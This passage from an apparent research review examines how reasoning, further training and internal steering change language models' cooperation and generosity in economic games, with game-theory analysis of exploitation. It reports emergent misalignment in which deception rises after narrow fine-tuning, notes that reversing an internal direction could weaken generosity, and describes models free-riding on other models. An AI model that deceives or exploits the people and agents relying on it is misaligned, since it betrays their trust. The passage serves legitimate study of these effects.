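A preference might also fail when a model thinks harder about the same choice. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a public goods game once, with three other players. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. They then compared models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts, running each game 100 times:

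| Models compared | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

The reasoning models also gave away less in the dictator game. Li and Shirado compare this to the theory that people are generous by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, though that effect has not replicated well in people.

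The size of the effect in models is uncertain too. Claude, the clearest case in the table of one model with its reasoning switched on and off, cooperated only slightly less with reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in many ways besides reasoning. The experiment with 15 steps avoids this problem, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", an instruction that would probably make it selfish.

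The three newer models in the study by de Melo and colleagues all reason before answering, and they cooperated readily with generous partners. This doesn't refute Li and Shirado, who measured cooperation in one-shot games. Cooperating usually earns more in a repeated game, so even a model that reasoning had made selfish would cooperate until the last round. GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating in the last round, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't.

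The comparison between older and newer models is also limited because, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. When they reduced the newer models' thinking time, the models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement may come from training. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in a single new model and have it play the same games once and repeatedly.

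Reasoning probably makes many models respond more to the payoffs, which reduces cooperation when defecting has the higher payoff and can increase it when cooperating does. I don't think these results show that reasoning makes models selfish in general.

### Further training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model became less honest on a separate test.

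If good behaviour can be lost this way, a developer who trains a generous model for a new job might make it less generous without noticing. But later studies disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. But when the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data while keeping its meaning, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

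A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours changed and why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several behaviours separately and found that deception rose most consistently, while other changes varied between models. Answers also became less coherent in every model, so some bad answers may reflect damage to the model's abilities rather than a change in what it values. The study used language models as judges, which can misread intent, and trained each model only once on each dataset.

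Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers could perhaps use this to decide where to test most carefully.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant wording changes, so it may help with the wording problems described above. But according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), it can also entrench bad behaviour the model already has. Developers should therefore check a model's preferences before making them harder to change.

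These studies measured things like honesty and harmful advice, not sharing or reciprocity, so they are only indirect evidence about prosocial preferences. Saponara and colleagues provide a more direct example. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the centipede game that could end in an equal split, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn onwards. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting the earlier model's tendency to please people, though nobody outside the company knows whether this was the reason. A user who relied on GPT-5.1's cooperation would have lost it in an update.

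Training can also make good behaviour more robust. Singh trained models with moral rewards similar to those of Tennant and colleagues, then gave them role instructions that conflicted with the training. On a scale from 0 to 1, these instructions worsened the choices of an untrained 27-billion-parameter model by 0.162 on average, and those of a trained one by 0.031. Training with random rewards did not protect models in this way, so the moral content of the reward seems to matter.

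But the trained model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgement fell by about 11 percentage points, one kind of role-play still had a substantial effect, and the results for smaller models were less clear. The experiment also gave the conflicting instructions through the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the trained behaviour would survive another round of training.

### One direction for many kinds of generosity

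Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal causes of generosity in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. Changing one word of the dictator-game prompt from "selfish" to "generous" raised the model's average gift from 22.1% to 49.1%. They picked out the 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, that best distinguished the two prompts and kept doing so when the wording and amounts changed.

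A feature can differ between the prompts without affecting the gift. To test for an effect, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values from the selfish prompt:

| Features replaced | Fall in average giving |
| --- | --- |
| 328 features more active in multi-step reasoning tasks | 10.3 percentage points |
| 327 features more active in quick judgements | 1.0 percentage point |
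| A random sample of the remaining features | 0.6 percentage points |

The two prompts differed by 27 points, so the first group alone accounted for more than a third of the gap. Most features linked to words such as "split" and "equal" also belonged to this group. Fairness in this model therefore seems to depend on the parts that are active during deliberation, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that deliberation makes models less generous. Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels describe when the features are active and don't imply that the model thinks as people do.

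A single direction that combines the first two groups of features changed Llama's behaviour in the trust, public goods and ultimatum games. Zhang and colleagues derived it only from dictator-game prompts, but adding it more than doubled the amount the model sent in the trust game, and subtracting it cut that amount to almost nothing.

If the same internal direction affects giving, trusting and contributing, developers may be able to strengthen all three behaviors by training only one of them. But somebody could also weaken all three at once by reversing the direction's sign. If each game had its own mechanism, an attacker would have to find and reverse every one, though developers would also have had to train every one.

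Harmful traits may have a similar structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar internal directions in separately misaligned models. In its own tests, three of the five most important locations in the network's attention mechanism recurred in every misaligned version. In the financial-advice experiment, adding a direction for honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, but didn't restore the original model. Singh likewise found that adding one direction to a model without moral training reproduced most of the protection that such training had given.

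How much the reversibility matters depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its internal activity directly. Users of a closed model usually can't, but they can still write prompts, and a single word moved Llama's giving by 27 points. Developers could also measure the shared direction after each round of training, which might reveal a loss of generosity before users notice it. The evidence about giving comes from one small model, though, and larger models may organise their preferences differently.

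### Why unconditional altruism is exploitable

A preference can also be too robust. An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate back. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the partner gets 4 points each round by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, while the altruist gets nothing. Their combined score falls from 6 points a round to 4, so exploitation is wasteful as well as unfair.

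A threat to retaliate can change the partner's incentives if the two are likely to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another one. The agent cooperates at first, but if its partner ever defects, it defects in every later round. A selfish partner who always cooperates expects:

R + pR + p²R + … = R / (1 − p)

If he defects, he gets T once and then P in each later round, because his best response to permanent defection is to defect as well:

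T + pP + p²P + … = T + pP / (1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − p)T + pP, which rearranges to:

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, this is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. The table shows the selfish partner's expected total for different values of p.

| Chance of another round | He cooperates | He defects against an agent that retaliates | He defects against an unconditional altruist |
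| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.75 | 4.25 | 5 |
| One third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 30 | 13 | 40 |

Defecting against the altruist is always better, and the gain grows with the length of the relationship. Even with retaliation, cooperation is harder to sustain when the temptation to defect is larger. The 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* include a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff (T) of 5, where sustaining cooperation requires at least a one-half chance of another round, and another with T = 7, where it requires at least a two-thirds chance.

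With permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving agent could respond only to its partner's last move and ignore each defection with probability f. A partner who defects once gains 1 point now but risks losing 3 in the next round. If the chance of another round is p, the partner has no reason to defect when 3p(1 − f) is at least 1. If p is 90%, the agent can forgive up to 63% of defections and still make cooperation worthwhile, whereas an unconditional altruist forgives all of them, which gives its partner no reason to cooperate.

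Language models have exploited each other in this way. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932. GPT-4o wasn't an unconditional altruist, since it contributed less over time when it played with o1, but it responded too late to protect its earnings.

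An altruist can avoid exploitation without becoming selfish or spiteful. Suppose her w is 0.5. Being exploited is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her, and mutual defection is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so in a single round she would let her partner exploit her. But mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. If defecting for one round would persuade him to cooperate afterwards, she would lose 0.5 now and gain 2.5 in every later round, so retaliating would serve her altruistic preferences as well as her own interests.

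Influencing a partner's future behaviour is no longer a reason to cooperate in the last round. A player who knows that her partner will cooperate anyway can safely defect. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model they are dealing with could time a defection to exploit it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which always cooperated with generous partners to the end, would be an easy target.
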